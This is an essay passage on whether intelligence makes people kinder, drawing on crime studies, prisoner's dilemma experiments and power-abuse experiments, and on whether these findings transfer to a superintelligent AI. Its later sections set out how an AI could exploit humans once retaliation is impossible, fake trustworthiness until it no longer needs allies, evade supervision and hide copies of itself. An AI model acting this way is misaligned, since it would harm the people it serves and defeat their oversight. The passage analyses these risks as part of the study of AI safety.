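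The largest study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), linked the test scores of 700,514 men in Sweden to their criminal records up to 2009. Violent crimes included assault, robbery, threats and homicide, but not sexual crimes. Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6% had at least one violent conviction. These men scored on average 0.72 SDs, or about 11 IQ points, lower than the others, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly -0.18.

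### Why the link with crime exists

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, found no significant difference in IQ between 13-year-old offenders who were known to the police and those who were not. Both groups scored lower than children who had not offended. If more intelligent offenders were better at avoiding detection, the undetected group should have had higher IQs than the detected group.

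This is good evidence about the kind of trouble 13-year-olds get into, but much weaker evidence about fraud, which a clever adult could more easily hide. Differences in who gets caught may also explain some of the link in adults. *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study of 257 San Diego students in which IQ correlated with self-reported crime at only -0.08 for minor offences and -0.16 for serious ones. These correlations are weaker than those for registered crime, but still negative.

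Frisell and colleagues' estimate of the link barely changed when they adjusted for family income, living with a single mother and the size of the town. Poverty was another possible explanation, because poor children tend to score lower on tests and to grow up around more crime. In *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993) likewise found that the link among 13-year-old boys remained after they adjusted for class, race and how hard the boys tried on the test. Effort matters because a boy who dislikes authority might not try on an IQ test.

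Income and town size capture only part of a childhood, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers, who share parents and usually a home and a neighbourhood. These shared factors can't explain why one brother has a conviction and the other doesn't. The researchers used a probit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much the risk of a violent conviction fell with each higher band of ability. The coefficient was -0.19 when they treated full brothers as unrelated men, and -0.10 when they compared each man with his own brother.

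If a man has a 6.6% risk of a violent conviction, a man one standard deviation more intelligent would have a risk of about 3% under the first estimate and about 4.4% under the second.

Some of this shrinkage occurs because comparing brothers removes the ability they share but keeps all the random error in their test scores, so error makes up more of the remaining variation. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, with a test as reliable as this one probably was, error alone would have reduced the coefficient to between -0.17 and -0.14. The actual coefficient, -0.10, is about 60 to 70% of that. So something brothers share, in their genes or upbringing, seems to account for roughly a third of the link.

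The half-brothers fit this explanation. The coefficient was -0.13 for those who grew up together and -0.16 for those who grew up apart, so the link shrank less when the men had less in common. Genes probably play some part. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History* reports on a study of more than a million Swedish men, in which the sons of men with criminal records had lower test scores. The researchers attributed this to genes that father and son share rather than to the father's behaviour.

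Most of the link between intelligence and crime remains when brothers are compared, and intelligence may well have some direct effect on crime. It could work through school. A boy who finds lessons hard may fail, drop out and have little to lose by breaking the law. But school can't fully explain the link, because *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study in which IQ at the age of three already correlated with later registered crime at -0.25. Frisell and colleagues add that low ability goes with conduct problems even before children start school. They also warn against estimating school's role by simply adjusting for school performance, since other causes of crime affect school performance too.

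Self-control is also a popular explanation. Thompson cites research in which less intelligent people acted more impulsively, and suggests that they are less able to weigh the good and bad consequences of their actions. But questionnaires provide little support for this, since general mental ability correlates with self-control at only 0.01 across 36,714 people in Stanek and Ones' table. Perhaps less intelligent people are no more impulsive by temperament, but are worse at foreseeing how a particular crime will turn out. For example, someone who robs a shop near their home, where they could be recognized, may have planned badly rather than acted on impulse.

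On average, more intelligent men don't score higher on compassion or lower on aggression, as we would expect if they were less violent because they felt more for their victims. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most people who fill in personality questionnaires are students or workers. Few of them have committed violent crimes, so the questionnaires could miss a difference that exists mainly among violent offenders. But more intelligent men could obey the law without being any kinder than men who break it, because they usually have other ways to get money and more to lose by going to prison.

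### Giving and helping

People don't give to charity to avoid prison, which is one reason they might not rob others. But giving is also imperfect evidence of kindness, because intelligent people earn somewhat more on average, and richer people can give more without caring more.

*Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which verbal ability predicted both whether people gave to charity and how much they gave, even after the researchers adjusted for income, wealth, education, health and personality. It also cites economic games in which more intelligent people were more generous, and a study in which people with better mathematical and verbal skills did more voluntary and community work.

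In their own study, 759 Chinese students solved abstract visual puzzles and then rated themselves on statements about helping, such as having listened to a friend's complaints. Puzzle scores correlated at 0.29 with self-rated helping and at 0.30 with self-rated empathy, much higher than the correlations in the big meta-analyses. Some of the difference might be due to the helping scale, which asks more about what people have done than about what they are like, or to the particular sample.

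The result also depended on mindfulness, a tendency to pay attention to the present moment. Among students one standard deviation above average in mindfulness, the more intelligent ones reported helping others slightly less. Guo and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Because the link between intelligence and helping reversed when another ordinary trait varied, it is a weak basis for predicting how a different kind of mind would behave.

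Guo and colleagues offer several reasons why intelligent people might help more, none of which requires them to care more about other people. They may better understand the long-term rewards of a good reputation. Helping is less of a sacrifice for them, because they have more to give and can more easily earn it back. They may also be better at noticing what someone needs and working out how to provide it.

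### Effective altruists and organ donors

Another approach is to start with extremely generous people and ask whether they reason unusually well. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two such groups with 176 ordinary people. One group was 119 effective altruists, who belong to a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible, often by funding charities for distant strangers. The other was 65 people who had given an organ, nearly always a kidney, to a stranger.

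Both groups were also generous in other ways. The effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income on average and the organ donors 10.5%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary people. In one task, participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who could be anyone from a close friend to a stranger. Both groups chose to share more often than the ordinary people did, and the organ donors were the most generous.

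The effective altruists enjoyed hard thinking more than the ordinary people did, and they did better on word problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. But they were no more empathetic, and they were somewhat worse at recognising emotions in written statements. The organ donors reported more concern for people in trouble than the ordinary people did, and fewer psychopathic traits, such as callousness. They scored below the ordinary people on one set of reasoning problems and above them on another.

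So neither exceptional reasoning nor exceptional empathy is necessary for people to make large sacrifices for strangers. The comparison can't show that reasoning made the effective altruists generous, because their movement prizes careful argument and probably attracts people who already like it. Law and colleagues also gave no IQ test, and their measures of reasoning partly reflect how much people enjoy thinking and how willing they say they are to change their minds.

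Law and colleagues then looked for differences within each group. They combined the empathy measures into one score and the reasoning measures into another, and tested whether each score predicted altruism when the other was held constant. Both scores predicted several measures of impartial altruism, meaning concern that doesn't depend on how close the other person is. For example, among both effective altruists and organ donors, people who scored higher on either empathy or reasoning directed more of their donations to the more effective charities.

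Empathy predicted a more impartial attitude to helping in all three groups, while reasoning did so only among the effective altruists. Among the ordinary people, empathy was the stronger predictor overall. The samples were small, especially the sample of organ donors, and the researchers ran 21 of these analyses, so any single result could be due to chance.

However, better reasoners gave away a smaller share of their income, among both the effective altruists and the ordinary people. Because this is a share, the difference can't simply reflect how much they earned. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make people more aware of what else they could do with the money, or that it may mainly affect where people give rather than how much.

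### Kind feeling, lawful conduct and impartial concern

The evidence gives different answers for three things that people often run together when they say that intelligent people are "nicer".

The best estimate of the link between intelligence and kind feelings is close to zero. This is evidence against Rafizadeh's claim that the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, and equally against the idea that great intelligence makes people cold.

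More intelligent people tend to break the law less, and this pattern extends well into the upper half of the intelligence range. But it may exist mostly because crime is not worth the risk for intelligent men, and that reason would not apply to a machine nobody could punish.

Reasoning seems to promote impartial concern, but perhaps only in people who already care. Law and colleagues found a suggestive pattern among their ordinary participants. Better reasoning was associated with attaching more importance to doing good effectively in people with high empathy, but less in people with low empathy.

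## Why do intelligent people cooperate, and do they still do so when nobody can resist them?

We can't tell from a clean criminal record whether an intelligent person dislikes hurting people or only wants to avoid prison. Experimental games provide slightly better evidence of motive, because the researcher sets the payoff for each choice and can change the reward for behaving well.

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cares only about points should defect, since 5 beats 3 against a cooperator and 1 beats 0 against a defector. Two such players end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

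Repeating the game changes this, because players can respond to what happened last time. Suppose both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects still gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but only 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on *w*, the value to the player of a point in the next round relative to a point now. For example, *w* could be 0.9 because the player is impatient or because there is a 10% chance that the game will end before the next round.

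Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Betraying now is worth 5 + *w* + *w*² + …, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4*w* for betraying, so cooperating is at least as good if *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who values the next round at least half as much as this one should therefore cooperate with a grim-trigger partner, even without any goodwill.

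### Cleverer groups cooperate more

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their school's average SAT score. Because the comparison is between schools, the difference could partly reflect something else about selective universities, although the result survived several robustness checks. A forum post, *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, adds that universities are a narrow sample of humanity, and that a sample of humans implies nothing about an AI without human motives.

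In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) avoided the problem of comparing schools by sorting students within one university, Warwick. The students first solved abstract visual puzzles. Two days later, they returned to play for 45 minutes in a room with either the higher or the lower scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were formed, and when they asked roughly 100 of them afterwards, only one or two had guessed.

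Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, each player started again with someone new.

In the first five games, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% among the higher scorers and settled at about 40% among the lower scorers. Proto and colleagues sorted some students by personality instead. More agreeable students cooperated more at first, but the difference faded. Conscientiousness also had only a temporary effect.

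Proto and colleagues favour consistency as the explanation. Psychologists call it "goal neglect" when someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. The lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players cooperated, so they gave up a profitable arrangement for 2 extra units. These small lapses added up because each one gave the partner a reason to defect too. The higher scorers were, if anything, slightly quicker to punish a defector.

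Two further games support this account. In a stag hunt, both players do best by choosing the same option, and neither can gain by abandoning it. The two groups settled on that option equally fast and stuck to it. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different outcomes but both get nothing if they fail to coordinate, so the fair solution is to take turns. The higher scorers learned to do this slightly faster, but pairs in both groups kept taking turns once they had started. Intelligence mattered most when players had to give up a small immediate gain for a larger one later.

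Higher intelligence did not seem to make the students kinder. Proto and colleagues asked them whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and higher and lower scorers gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, cooperation was similarly low in both groups, except in one unusual session of higher scorers. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, calls the higher scorers' cooperation "payoff sensitive and not automatic".

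The formula for grim trigger doesn't fully explain why cooperation was so low in the shorter games. With these payoffs, cooperation should be worthwhile once *w* reaches (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, and *w* was far above that even in the shorter games. But the formula assumes that the partner is certain to start by cooperating. A player who thinks the partner may always defect risks getting 12 units in the first round by cooperating, instead of 25 by defecting. If every partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, at least 16% must play grim trigger for opening with cooperation to be worthwhile in the longer games, and at least 38% in the shorter games. So the players may have understood the value of future rounds but distrusted one another.

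That distrust would often have been justified among the lower scorers. According to an early draft of the research, quoted in *Cooperative smarts* (2015), they had a more than 50% probability of defecting every time, while almost none of the higher scorers always defected.

Patience is another possible explanation. Jones connects the college results to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's advice that cooperation grows when players are patient and perceptive. People who do well on intelligence tests are, on average, somewhat more willing to wait for a larger reward. But that kind of patience can't explain much of the Warwick results, because the next round was only seconds away. The future mattered there mainly because the game would probably continue.

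### Strangers, and partners known to be less able

Repeated games give a clever egoist a reason to cooperate, so games played only once reveal more about motives. In a trust game, the first player can send money to the second, who can return some of it or keep everything. An egoistic second player would keep it all, so an egoistic first player who expected this would send nothing.

In an article on a trust game played by trainee truck drivers, Jones notes that the more intelligent trainees sent more money as first players, though one might expect the less intelligent to be the naive ones who sent it. The more intelligent trainees may have been betting shrewdly on other people's decency. The second player's choice is harder to explain as a bet, because no later move can reward it. Proto and colleagues report that, as second players, the more intelligent trainees returned more than others did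 when the first player had been generous, and less when the first player had not.

This is the best evidence in these games that clever people are not simply calculating their own gain. But they showed reciprocity, which includes being harsher to people who have not earned better treatment. They may also have been following a habit from ordinary life, where people often meet again and reputations spread. Such a habit can persist in a single anonymous game even if people have it only because it benefits them elsewhere.

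The Warwick students didn't know how intelligent their partners were. When Proto and colleagues mixed students of different ability in the same room, cooperation rose among both the more and less able, and their earnings converged by the end. There was little sign that the more able players exploited the less able, who earned more than they did when they played only each other.

Knowing how their puzzle score compared with their partner's made people less cooperative. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) ran games with 430 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. Some saw their own score and their partner's approximate score while they played, and others saw a blank space.

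In the prisoner's dilemma, players who could see that their partner had scored lower were about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round. The wider the gap, the less they cooperated. The lower scorers changed their behaviour less, so they more often cooperated with someone who defected, and lost about 2.3 units on average in the first round. The higher scorers didn't gain significantly from this. Lambrecht and colleagues interpret the higher scorers' behaviour as distrust, since a partner who doesn't understand the game may well defect.

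Distrust can't explain the results in the battle of the sexes. When each outcome paid 48 to the player who preferred it and 25 to the other, players who knew they were the cleverer one insisted on their own favourite more often. When the other player would get only 12, they tended to give way instead. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that they expected more resistance from a partner with more to lose. If so, the cleverer players insisted when they thought their partner would yield. But nobody in these experiments was helpless, because even the least able player could refuse to go along and leave both with nothing.

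### When the other side can't answer back

Suppose one side can no longer retaliate or leave. The stronger player can then take 5 points every round while the weaker one gets 0. Cooperation is still worth 3/(1 − *w*) to the stronger player, but exploitation is now worth 5/(1 − *w*), which is more for every value of *w*, however patient the stronger player is.

Patience even increases the temptation to exploit, because a patient exploiter values a long series of future gains, much as a patient cooperator does. Exploitation beats cooperation by 2/(1 − *w*) points, which is 4 points if *w* is 0.5 and 20 points if *w* is 0.9.

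Most real victims have some chance of hitting back. Let *r* be the chance that the weaker side can retaliate. If it can, it defects forever after the first betrayal, and if it can't, the stronger side keeps collecting 5 each round. By the same algebra as before, the stronger side does at least as well by cooperating only if *r* × *w* is at least 0.5, where *w* is the weight it puts on the next round. When retaliation is certain, a weight of 0.5 is enough. When the chance of retaliation is 60%, the weight has to be at least 0.83. At 50% or below, a selfish player who discounts the future at all does better by betraying.

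Intelligence can therefore make people more or less cooperative. It helps them stick to a profitable agreement, as it did at Warwick, but it also helps them hide a betrayal, or disarm the other side first, which lowers *r*. The studies of students measure the first effect but almost none of the second, because the rules of the game fixed what the other player could do.

A selfish player might still treat a helpless partner well if good treatment made the partner more productive, as a farmer feeds a working horse. In the model, exploitation would then yield less than 5. This protects the weaker side only while its work is worth having.

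Cooperation would last longer if the stronger player cared about the weaker one. Suppose it values each of the other's points at a fraction *a* of its own. Cooperation is then worth 3 + 3*a* per round, while exploitation is worth 5 because the victim gets nothing. Cooperation is worth more whenever *a* is above two-thirds, however impatient the player is and however weak the partner. But the player must have a final goal that includes the other side's welfare, and in this model neither cleverness nor patience produces that goal.

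### Kings and laboratory leaders

Hereditary rulers are a good test because they got their power by birth, so they weren't selected for being ruthless enough to win it. Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who expected virtues to go with mental ability, studied them in *The relation between intellect and morality in rulers* (1936). He found that royals who were rated higher for intellect tended to be rated higher for morality too.

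The ratings are a serious weakness. Thorndike used a method that Frederick Adams Woods had invented for European royal families, which turns the descriptions in biographical reference works into scores. A biographer who admired a king could easily have called him both wise and good. Thorndike himself had named this problem the halo effect. Thorndike (1920) described the official ratings of 129 teachers, in which superiors' scores for general merit correlated at 0.68 with their scores for intellect and at 0.63 with their scores for voice. A pleasant voice is hardly that good a guide to teaching. If a general impression can inflate the correlations between ratings of people whom the rater has met, it could also produce a large correlation between intellect and morality among kings rated from biographies, even if the two traits were unrelated.

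Woods also had a reason to welcome a pattern in which good qualities occurred together in the same families. According to *An "American Galton"* (2025), a history of his work, he was a eugenicist who developed the method to show that heredity was the main source of intelligence and morality.

Even if clever rulers tended to behave better than dull ones, we would not know how power had changed either group. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had nineteen of his brothers strangled so that none could challenge him. A cleverer sultan might have been gentler in general and still have done the same, since a living brother was a real threat. Most monarchs also had to fear rebellious nobles and foreign armies, so they may have behaved well partly because others could resist them.

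Experiments can isolate the effect of power by assigning it at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some participants leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers would receive. A leader could take more, but every 5 units gained cost the followers 6. The researchers varied the leaders' power by changing their number of followers and range of options.

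In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers took more at the group's expense, as did leaders with more options. In the second, with 240, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and the researchers told the leaders the result. They then followed the leaders' decisions over time. Leaders who had scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The worst abuses came from leaders with both high power and high testosterone.

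Bendahan and colleagues model a leader who gains money from each extra unit taken but feels discomfort at taking more than people accept as fair. They expect power to reduce that discomfort. In this model, a leader who felt none would take the maximum at any level of power. The experiment may therefore understate how much an agent without human feelings about fairness would take, but it also shows that many people restrain themselves to some degree when no follower can stop them.

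Not everyone abuses power, as Mead et al. (2018) also stress. They expected power to affect people with high testosterone most, by making them feel entitled to more than others. An AI has no hormones, so this explanation gives no reason to think that power would corrupt it in the same way. But an AI that had behaved well only because it was weak could still exploit people once it gained power, without any change in its motives.

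### Animals, conquered peoples and babies

The inequality in these experiments was slight compared with that between people and other animals. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Few people who eat chickens wish them harm. People want cheap meat, and chickens can't raise its price by resisting.

How well an animal fares depends mostly on what people want from it. Pigs are probably about as clever as dogs, but people in many countries keep dogs as companions and pigs in crowded sheds. Wild animals often suffer even when people want nothing from them. Orangutans, for example, lose their forest because people clear it to produce palm oil.

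An AI would have no appetite for meat, which removes one reason for harm, but in the orangutans' case a use for their land was reason enough. A stronger objection to the comparison is that animals can't negotiate, while people can make promises, understand threats and do skilled work. An AI might therefore trade with people, though humans could never have traded with orangutans. By the reasoning above, that would help for as long as the AI got more from human cooperation than from the resources people use.

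People have also become kinder to some animals that could do nothing in return. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, after campaigners had persuaded the public that whales mattered. By then, though, few people needed whale oil. Concern for animals is real, but it tends to prevail when people have little to lose, and it's much weaker when they would have to give up cheap meat. Humans are also one species with one set of evolved drives, so billions of us still provide only one example of how a much more intelligent kind of creature treats the others.

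In colonial conquest, both the powerful and the powerless were human. In 1532, the Spanish adventurer Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Atahualpa offered a room full of gold for his freedom, and his subjects delivered it. But he had no means of making the Spaniards keep the bargain, and they executed him the following year.

But Pizarro's advantages were steel, horses, local allies and the smallpox that had already weakened the empire, not a superior intellect. Conquest is therefore poor evidence about how intelligence affects motives. It is better evidence about what people with ordinary human feelings, and in this case a religion that preached mercy, may do to others who can't resist.

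The history of North America fits the repeated game more closely, because the balance of power changed while the peoples involved stayed the same. In the eighteenth century, French and British officials courted the Native nations around the Great Lakes with gifts and treaties, since each empire needed allies against the other. After the War of 1812, those nations had no rival empire to turn to, and the United States pushed many of them off their land. Other things also changed, especially the number of settlers who wanted farms, so the loss of bargaining power was not the only cause.

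Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its empire in 1833 is a counterexample to the view that people cooperate only for strategic reasons. Revolts had made slavery more costly, but the enslaved people could not have forced Parliament to act. Many people who signed petitions against slavery had nothing to gain from ending it. They cared about people who couldn't repay them, which is the only motive in the model that still leads people to cooperate when retaliation is impossible.

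Another example, from Hinton in 2025, is a mother and her baby. A newborn can't punish its mother or offer her anything in trade, yet she gets up several times a night when it cries. The baby is much weaker and less intelligent than its mother, but it gets what it needs because she wants it to do well.

It's less convincing as a case of control. The baby can demand food or comfort, but the mother decides what it eats, where it lives and which of its demands to ignore. That arrangement is good for a baby if the mother is wise, but adults might not want to live under it permanently, even with a devoted guardian. The baby will also grow up, and much of a parent's work is preparing the child to manage alone, whereas humanity might never catch up with a superintelligence.

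Parental care sometimes fails, too. Some parents neglect or kill their children, and relatives, neighbours and courts step in when they can. A baby's safety depends partly on other adults who are as strong as its parents. If humanity depended on a superintelligence as a baby depends on its parents, there might be nobody strong enough to step in.

### Could institutions bind a superintelligence?

Perhaps people behave tolerably well mainly because other people make them. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at a machine-learning conference, argues that the basic problem of every human society is getting self-interested people to act for others' good. Societies solve it by classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, through gossip, custom, courts and legislatures, and then bringing individuals into line. They do this without giving everyone the same inborn preferences.

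This view fits a good deal of the evidence. More intelligent men commit fewer crimes but don't describe themselves as more compassionate, and cleverer students cooperated only when the game gave them enough reason to. The view also suggests that clever people behave well partly because of the police, their employers and their neighbours. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people don't yet constrain AI agents.

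The institutional view doesn't explain all cooperation. Some people give kidneys to strangers though no law requires it, and the truck drivers returned money when no one could punish them for keeping it. Institutions also need people who are willing to enforce them, often against their own interests, because judges who were pure egoists would take every bribe they safely could.

Human institutions can keep people cooperating more easily because no human is much stronger than all the others. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Even a dictator has to sleep, and he needs guards who could turn on him. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and used copies of itself as guards would not depend on anyone's loyalty in this way.

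A superintelligence would probably stop needing a good reputation early on. Guo and colleagues suggest that helping others shows that a person is trustworthy, which attracts allies and mates. An AI doesn't want a mate, but it might want allies, and while it did, it would have a reason to look trustworthy. An AI that planned to betray its allies once it no longer needed them would have the same reason.

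Punishment requires someone to notice the offence and be able to impose a penalty. Voudouris and colleagues list limited human attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond the checker's expertise among the main weaknesses in supervising AI. Both problems grow as the AI becomes more capable. Penalising it is also difficult, because turning off one copy does little to a system that has hidden another elsewhere. Courts and contracts have the same weakness, because they ultimately depend on officials who can seize property or people.

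A balance of power is more promising. Humans who could not restrain a superintelligence might rely on several AIs of similar strength to watch one another. An AI that broke an agreement would then face retaliation from an equal, so it would again have a reason to cooperate. But powers that restrain each other do not always protect a weaker party. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves by dividing Poland. Rival AIs would protect people only if at least one of them cared about people or needed them.

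The remaining possibility is that the AI internalises a norm, so that it feels something like the discomfort in Bendahan and colleagues' model and would obey even with nobody watching. *Alignment is social* proposes building "normatively competent" agents, training models to justify their behaviour in debate, and having human juries judge what models do. An agent that could predict a jury's verdict would be easier to live with, but the same skill would help a hostile agent work out what to hide. Competence with norms protects us from an agent too strong to punish only if the agent also wants to follow them.

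Outside enforcement is therefore most useful before a system becomes superintelligent, while people still control its electricity and computers and can refuse to expand its powers. During that period, a selfish AI and a kind one could have equally good records, because both would benefit from behaving well.

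## How far can a pattern found among people be extended?

The correlation between intelligence and compassion is 0.26 with the Project Talent survey and -0.01 without it. Using either figure to predict compassion from an ability score is reasonable for a person, but someone hoping for a kind superintelligence might extend the calculation to a much higher score.

Someone 3 SDs above average in ability has an IQ of 145. If the correlation between ability and compassion is 0.26, the best guess is that this person's compassion is 0.26 × 3 = 0.78 SDs above average. People with that IQ vary around the guess with an SD of √(1 − 0.26²), or 0.97, so they differ from one another almost as much as people in general do. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 21% of them are less compassionate than average. If the correlation is -0.01, the best guess is 0.03 SDs below average, and the share rises to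 about 51%.

### Fifty standard deviations

Suppose a superintelligence is 50 SDs more intelligent than the average person. Multiplying by 0.26 gives the meaningless prediction that it will be 13 SDs more compassionate than average.

The first problem with placing a machine 50 standard deviations (SDs) above the human average is that an IQ score is a rank. Test-makers work out what share of people someone outscores and convert that into a position on a bell curve. An IQ of 130 means doing better than about 98% of people. Fifty SDs above average would be an IQ of 850, which only one person in N would reach, where N is a number with more than 500 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits. If a machine outscores everyone, its rank can't show how far ahead it is.

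The figure of 13 is no better. On a compassion questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.8 and an SD of 0.6, the highest possible score is only 2 SDs above average.

Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. The correlation of -0.01 came from a sample of 3,021 people. In a sample that size, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.035 either way, so the true figure might be anywhere from about -0.045 to 0.025. That range hardly matters for the person with an IQ of 145, but it means the machine could be anywhere from about 2 SDs colder than the average person to about 1 SD warmer.

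Long extrapolations can fail even for height, which has a proper unit. Men are about 175 cm tall on average, with an SD of about 7 cm, so a 5.25-metre bull giraffe is 50 SDs above the average man. Among men, each extra centimetre goes with roughly one extra kilogram. Extending that pattern to the giraffe gives a weight of about 430 kg, but the real figure is about 1,200 kg. The pattern is accurate for men, and no amount of data on men would show where it stops holding.

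### Why the tails come apart

If intelligence and kindness were correlated, the cleverest people would still rarely be the kindest, even within the human range. Gregory Lewis explains why in *Why the tails come apart*, where the "tails" are the far ends of a bell curve. Players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, but thousands of taller American men don't play in it. Scott Alexander's follow-up, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, uses data in which the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip.

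Perhaps very tall players are clumsy. Lewis thinks such hidden drawbacks are common, but shows that even without them, the people highest in a trait would tend not to be the highest in what it predicts. Suppose that wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If 10 people are 4 standard deviations (SDs) above average in intelligence, probably none of them is also 2 SDs above average in conscientiousness. Around 500 people are 3 SDs above average in intelligence, and about 11 of them should be at least that conscientious. Their two scores add up to 5 SDs or more, compared with about 4 for a typical member of the most intelligent group. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

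The same would happen with compassion. Someone who is one in a million for ability is about 4.75 SDs above average. Even with the generous correlation of 0.26, the best guess for their compassion is 1.24 SDs above average, and about 11% of people are more compassionate than that.

Lewis also describes a correlation as an angle. If two traits are drawn as arrows, r is the cosine of the angle between them. (Lewis writes "R-square", but the calculation needs r.) When r is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, and going 4 SDs along one arrow takes you only 2 SDs along the other. An r of 0.26 gives an angle of about 75 degrees, and an r of zero gives a right angle.

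AI companies select hard for ability, so they should expect to get much less kindness than ability, even if the two are correlated. In Lewis's model, expected kindness still rises with ability, though more slowly than ability itself, so this doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be unkind. But the model also assumes that everything else that affects kindness varies as it usually does. Those other factors average out to ordinary human nature among people, but they could average out to something quite different in an AI, and we can't learn what from a correlation measured in people.

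### A correlation carries over only if its causes do

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when a causal finding from one population holds in another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older.

To put invented numbers on it, suppose that the treatment adds 10 points to a young person's health score and 2 points to an old person's. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average gain there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. If only 40% of New Yorkers are young, their average gain is 5.2 points. Pearl and Bareinboim write the general rule as

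P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here, do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The researchers take the effect on each age group from Los Angeles and the size of each age group from New York.

This works only if young New Yorkers respond to the treatment the same way young Angelenos do. Suppose nobody recorded age, only language skill, which is correlated with age, and the two cities have different scores. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers score differently because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learned the language earlier. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

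One way to judge whether a finding extends to a new population is to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable that might work differently there. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that the same mechanism operates in both populations, and the researcher has to defend that claim. If every variable is marked, nothing transfers. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) addresses how to decide, for any such diagram, whether the two populations have enough in common, but the researcher still has to know which variables to mark.

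A simple diagram of why clever people behave well might contain ability, schooling, income, patience and conduct. Ability and schooling increase each other, and both increase income. Patience helps people stay in school and out of trouble. Income gives people something to lose, which improves their conduct. Ability may also improve conduct directly, by helping people foresee how a crime would turn out.

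Some of these causal links have good evidence behind them. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites estimates that starting school a year earlier adds about 5 IQ points and an extra year of basic education adds about 2. It also cites a gain of about 1 point for a year of higher education, but treats that estimate as doubtful. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic data to separate the two directions of causation, and found that intelligence affects schooling about as much as schooling affects intelligence. For patience, *The Effect of Schooling on Basic Cognition in Selected Nordic Countries* cites long-term studies in which self-control predicted school results and prosocial behaviour.

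The evidence that income affects conduct is weaker. In *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, each extra $15,000 of family income at age 15 went with a 23% lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings who turned 15 at different levels of family income. The study measured the parents' income, though, and an adult's own salary might still matter. It is more plausible that ability affects conduct directly, because Frisell and colleagues found that most of the link between ability and violent crime remained when they compared brothers.

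Few of these causal links would stay the same in an AI. Training takes the place of schooling, and it creates nearly all of the AI's ability, whereas schooling adds a few IQ points. But schools also teach children to share and take turns, which training on mathematics problems may not do. The link through income disappears unless the AI has money and would mind losing it. How much an AI values the future depends on how it was trained, and patience can favour exploitation when nobody can retaliate.

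Greater ability probably brings better foresight in an AI too, since a better planner should predict consequences better whatever it is made of. But the prospect of prison deters clever people from crime, and an AI may foresee no comparable punishment. Developers can also train an AI's conduct directly, so ability and good behaviour might rise together in AI for a different reason than in people.

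### Variation on one brain design

Everyone in the human studies also had a human brain, so that could not show up as a cause of any difference between them.

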